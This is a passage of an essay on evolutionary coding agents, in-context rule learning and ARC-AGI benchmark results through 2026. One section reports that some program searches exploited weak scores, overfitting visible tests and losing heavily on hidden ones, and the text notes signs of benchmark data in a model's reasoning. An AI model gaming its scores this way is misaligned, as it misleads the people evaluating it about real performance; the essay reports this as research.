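Better scores alone do not show that a search has found new structure. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examines 121 runs, each 100 rounds long, of four such agents on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. A language model sorted every edit into nine types, and its labels exactly matched a person's on 74.5% of a sample of 200 edits.

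The most common edit was to tune constants, but structural changes, such as replacing a 14-sided arrangement with two nested seven-sided ones, were among the edits most likely to improve the score. So although these systems can rewrite anything, they spend much of their effort adjusting parameters, which helps less often. They also waste effort, since about 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, and the final program was typically only four to six steps from the starting one.

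These systems might do better if they added DreamCoder's second phase. *PACE* (2026) points out that most of them treat each program as a single unit and argues that they should store smaller pieces of programs to reuse in later searches.

### Primitives and scores that people choose

The choice of primitives largely determines which programs are short enough for program induction to find. Chaudhuri warns that choosing a language is difficult and that an overly restrictive one can harm learning. The pen strokes that the Bayesian program learner uses for characters would not help it recognise faces.

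Ellis and colleagues tested how much a system needs at the start by giving DreamCoder only recursion and a few primitives from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp. After about five days on 64 processors, it had solved all 20 introductory programming problems and reinvented many of the standard operations for processing lists. With a universal language, poor primitives slow learning but don't rule out any program in principle. Systems like AlphaEvolve write in ordinary programming languages, so their primitives hardly limit them. Which programs they try depends instead on what the language model is likely to write.

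The need to score candidate programs is a more serious restriction. A search can test a matrix multiplication method exactly, and it can check solutions to puzzles like those in the ARC benchmark against the examples provided, but no simple program can score how good a history essay is or how wise a policy is. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that even in mathematics, experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

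A search can also find programs that exploit a weak score. Pelleriti and colleagues took the best programs that four systems found for competitive programming problems and ran them on hidden tests. Two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its visible score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606. Proofs in Lean avoid this weakness for claims that people can state precisely, though someone still has to state the right claim.

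### A proposer trained by gradient descent

Gradient descent set the weights of the language model that proposes the changes in these searches, and the search only selects among its proposals. The success of these searches therefore does not clearly support the view that structure has to come from somewhere other than gradient descent.

Random edits would rarely improve a program. Suppose an edit is 20 words long, with 1,000 possible words at each position. There are 10⁶⁰ such edits, nearly all of them nonsense. Even if 10⁴⁰ of them improved the program, a random search would need about 10²⁰ attempts to find one. Yet the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied often made progress within 100 rounds. The knowledge that makes such a short search possible is in the model's weights. Its designers did not build sorting methods or geometric arrangements into the architecture.

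People wrote the code the model learned from, so a critic can argue that the structure is still human. That is a fair point about where the ideas came from, but the original claim was about the learning method. If gradient descent could only tune numbers within a structure that designers supply, it could not have extracted these programming ideas from text, whoever wrote it. DreamCoder is a partial answer to the critic, because its network trains only on programs that the system found or made up and still helps it solve more tasks. But its new library functions come from compression, and gradient descent only learns when to use them.

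The evaluator is still essential, because a language model also proposes programs that look reasonable and fail. The search around the model may matter less. Pelleriti and colleagues cite work by Gideoni and colleagues showing that simple baselines can match complex evolutionary systems, and the circle-packing script had no database of programs. If that holds more widely, most of the structure in the winning programs comes from the language model, and improving the search will help less than improving the model or the evaluator.

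## Working out new rules at run time

When a language model helps to evolve programs, it draws on ideas from its training. It may not be able to work out a rule that its training did not contain, and Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python* argues that it can't. The network's weights stay fixed after training, so Chollet calls it a static database that allows only retrieval. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, which is the answer to a trick question, common on the internet, about one kilo of each.

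### A rule held in activations

Frozen weights do not by themselves limit a network to retrieval, because its activations (the numbers its units output) depend on everything in its input. A language model's input, called the context, can include worked examples. Suppose the context holds two pairs of numbers, x₁ → y₁ and x₂ → y₂, followed by a new number x. A simplified attention head could compare x with each example input and add up the example outputs accordingly:

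answer = 0.2 × (y₁ × x₁ × x + y₂ × x₂ × x)

Here 0.2 is a frozen weight.

| Examples in the context | New input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2, 2 → 4 | 7 | 0.2 × (14 + 56) = 14 |
| 1 → 3, 2 → 6 | 7 | 0.2 × (21 + 84) = 21 |
| 1 → 2.7, 2 → 5.4 | 7 | 0.2 × (18.9 + 75.6) = 18.9 |

The head uses the same weight whether it doubles, triples or multiplies by 2.7, because the multiplier exists only in the activations. The calculation matches a step of gradient descent on a model with one weight, y = wx, that starts at w = 0. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the two pairs and the learning rate is 0.2, one step moves w to 0.2 × (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂), which is the head's multiplier. A frozen network can therefore carry out a learning step on a smaller model that it holds in its activations.

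The head can only multiply by a constant, and its weight of 0.2 is right only when the squares of the example inputs add up to 5, as 1 and 4 do. In Perfors's terms, the frozen weights set the latent hypothesis space and the context makes one hypothesis in it explicit. A large model has a far bigger hypothesis space. It can also write a rule as text, read it back and correct it, which gives it more steps than it has layers.

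### New instructions from a few examples

Training can teach a network to work out new rules from its context. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages. In each one, the network saw some instructions with their correct outputs and then had to carry out new instructions, with no change to its weights in between.

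In one language, "lug" means a blue circle and "lug fep" means three blue circles. "Zup" means a yellow circle. The examples show it only by itself, but anyone who has understood "fep" can work out that "zup fep" means three yellow circles. After 14 examples, people followed new instructions exactly right about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. Lake and Baroni had also trained the network to copy people's typical mistakes.

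They presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, because a standard architecture had learned to combine familiar words in new ways. However, the network had practised on many languages of the same kind, and in a separate test it failed completely on commands that needed longer outputs than those in its training. Researchers have since asked large language models to find a much wider variety of rules. The longest record of the models' performance comes from a set of puzzles that Chollet published in 2019.

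### Puzzles that nobody can revise for

Each task in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the exact output. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with two examples in which short red lines serve as axes, and the solver has to draw a symmetrical cyan diamond around each.

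Chollet wanted a test that nobody could prepare for by memorising answers. Every task has its own rule, and the organisers keep the official test tasks hidden. Solvers need only what he calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry. Random guessing is very unlikely to work because a 10-by-10 output has 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Two people who tried the hidden tasks scored 97% and 98%, but a study cited by Vahdati and colleagues found that the average online worker solved 77% of a public set.

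Between 2019 and 2025, language models grew about 50,000-fold, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5, but the scores of base models, which answer without writing out long reasoning first, rose from 0% to only about 10%. If the puzzles could be solved mainly with stored patterns, that growth should have helped much more, so this part of the evidence fits Chollet's account well.

### Learning during the test

In 2024, the top entries in the ARC Prize, an annual competition, all adapted to each puzzle while working on it. Many used test-time training, which takes gradient steps on the puzzle's own examples before answering. The best open-source entry scored 53.5%. OpenAI's o3, previewed in December 2024, instead wrote out long chains of reasoning. It scored 76% at about $200 per task and 88% at over $20,000 per task. Chollet accepts that o3 showed signs of fluid intelligence, his term for the ability to handle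 problems one has not prepared for.

But o3's weights were also frozen, like those of the models that scored 10%. Chollet describes its long reasoning as a search during the test, so his database argument applies at most to a network that has to answer immediately.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format, but its rules take more steps, each depending on the last. Base models fell back to about 0%, and o3 fell to the low double digits. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) identify the refinement loop as the main advance of 2025. A refinement loop repeatedly makes small improvements to a candidate solution, using some signal of how good it is. The candidate can be a program, a piece of text or a set of weights.

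| System | What the loop improves | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetiq's software around Gemini 3 Pro | Solutions that the model proposes | – | 54% |
| NVARC, the competition winner | The weights of a pretrained model | – | 24% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 7 million parameters | Its own draft answer, up to 16 times | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC, 76,000 parameters | The weights of a new network for each puzzle | 20% | 4% |

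Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% without Poetiq's software, which raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. The scores come from different test sets, so small differences between them mean little.

CompressARC's score is low, but it bears most directly on what gradient descent can learn. The network starts from random weights and trains on only one puzzle, for about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. It could memorise the examples, because three 10-by-10 outputs contain about 1,000 bits of information, while its 76,000 parameters of 32 bits each could store 2.4 million. To discourage this, the loss measures the length of a description of the puzzle, counting both the information the network uses and the corrections its output needs. A rule that generates all three outputs gives a much shorter description than a copy of them, so minimising the loss favours the rule.

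Like DreamCoder, CompressARC favors short explanations, but it does not search through a list of programs. It solved a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, which shows that gradient descent can sometimes extract a new rule from a handful of examples. People again supplied part of the structure by building symmetries into the architecture.

Chollet and colleagues also found a problem with the benchmark. When they gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids as plain tables of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. They concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model, though they could not tell how much this raised its score.

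### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and chooses among the available actions without being told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs on each level compared with the median for people who finished that level. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

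ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Some mistakes were the kind Chollet's database would produce. The models treated unfamiliar games as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, and GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout. Other mistakes came from working out the rules poorly. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false theory that a click teleported its character. It never recovered on the second level, which required pushing objects.

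By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. (A harness is the software that passes a model its observations and carries out its actions.) ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the second harness and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game works. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve.

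Scores have risen a little further since then. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. With the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads at 81.2% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

### The shorthand that Astra invented

The standard harness discards a model's hidden reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes the model selects to carry forward. Astra therefore had to rely mainly on its notes to retain what it had worked out about a game. ARC Prize published some of these notes.

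In one game, the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms by pressing controls on the grid. Astra recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colour numbers. In another note, "rotate=(49,18)", the coordinates are the position of the control that rotates something. In a different game, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recording the turn, the player's position, that the player was carrying nothing, and the direction the player was facing.

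ARC Prize calls this an algebraic shorthand rather than a full programming language. It has the kind of structure Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, with an operation, an object and an amount in fixed positions, so the same parts can be reused in a new plan. The notes are text, so they do not show whether the activations behind them are organised the same way. But nobody designed this notation for the game, and Astra needed the information in it to continue.

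In another test, Astra could also run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols. A fourth program compared Astra's predictions with what happened on screen.

### What the harness contributes

If the same model scores 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around it, that software, called the harness, might be supplying the structure that the network lacks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that in July the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the game record once it passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 screens. OpenAI turned on two settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises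 old material instead of deleting it.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |

The memory features matter a lot for every model here, but they contain no information about any game. People playing the games also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's ruling that general settings available to all customers are fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark are not.

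With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with OpenAI's. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain probably came from a better record of what had happened in the game.

A harness can also give a model a method for working out a game's rules. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a system that has the model decide which objects are on the screen, write the game's rules as a program, check that program against the record of past moves, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% on the public games, reached 95.35% on them with the same weights. Part of the gain came from using a higher reasoning setting to replay games that scored below 80 and keeping the better result.

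This is the best evidence that a reasoning loop designed by people can supply something that training had not, in this case a procedure for finding rules. The model still had to come up with every rule. Astra then wrote its own game models, planners and prediction checks without Schema's instructions when it had a place to run code, so training seems to have supplied at least some of what earlier models needed from outside. The best score in the standard harness rose from under 1% in March to 81.2% in November. The harness stayed broadly the same, so most of that gain must come from the models, though the comparison is not exact because providers' interfaces to the harness differed in what they preserved.

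Entries in the 2026 competition support the same conclusion. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs won a mid-year prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. The team found that hand-made tools made the model worse, and credited its gains to better base models and to letting it see the board as an image. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test guesses about a game in short bursts of actions and save confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful scripts in files. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without changing any weights in response to the test games. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component.

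Search can also solve some tasks without a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) evolved short programs for ARC-AGI-2 using hand-written pattern detectors, and solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in about 30 seconds of processor time each. That was close to the third-place score in the 2025 competition, at a tiny fraction of the cost, but far below the scores of systems that use large models. In the final 2026 results, the best ARC-AGI-2 entry reached 91.25% on the hidden tasks, up from 24% a year earlier.

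### How much a bounded game can settle

ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, no randomness and a definite goal, and they all draw on the same small set of core knowledge. Models could also have trained on the 25 games that ARC Prize published, since the strongest models came out months after the launch and their developers do not disclose all their training data. ARC colours had already appeared in Gemini 3's reasoning, which suggests that it may have trained on ARC tasks.

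Even a model trained on thousands of similar games would have to work out the rules of a hidden game while playing it, as Lake and Baroni's network did with each new language. The claim that a frozen network can only retrieve what it has stored would therefore still be wrong. Gradient descent would have learned a procedure for finding rules within a family of tasks, though we don't know how large that family is. It is probably much larger than the one Lake and Baroni used, because the same models also solve ARC's static puzzles and write working software, but ARC-AGI-3 scores cannot measure its limits.

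As evidence of breadth beyond the games, the organisers cite a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. They argue that such work uses the same abilities to set goals, plan, remember and explore. A proof, like a game level, has an exact test of success, so both show what models can do once someone has stated the problem precisely. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is supposed to require new ideas, not just new uses of known ones.
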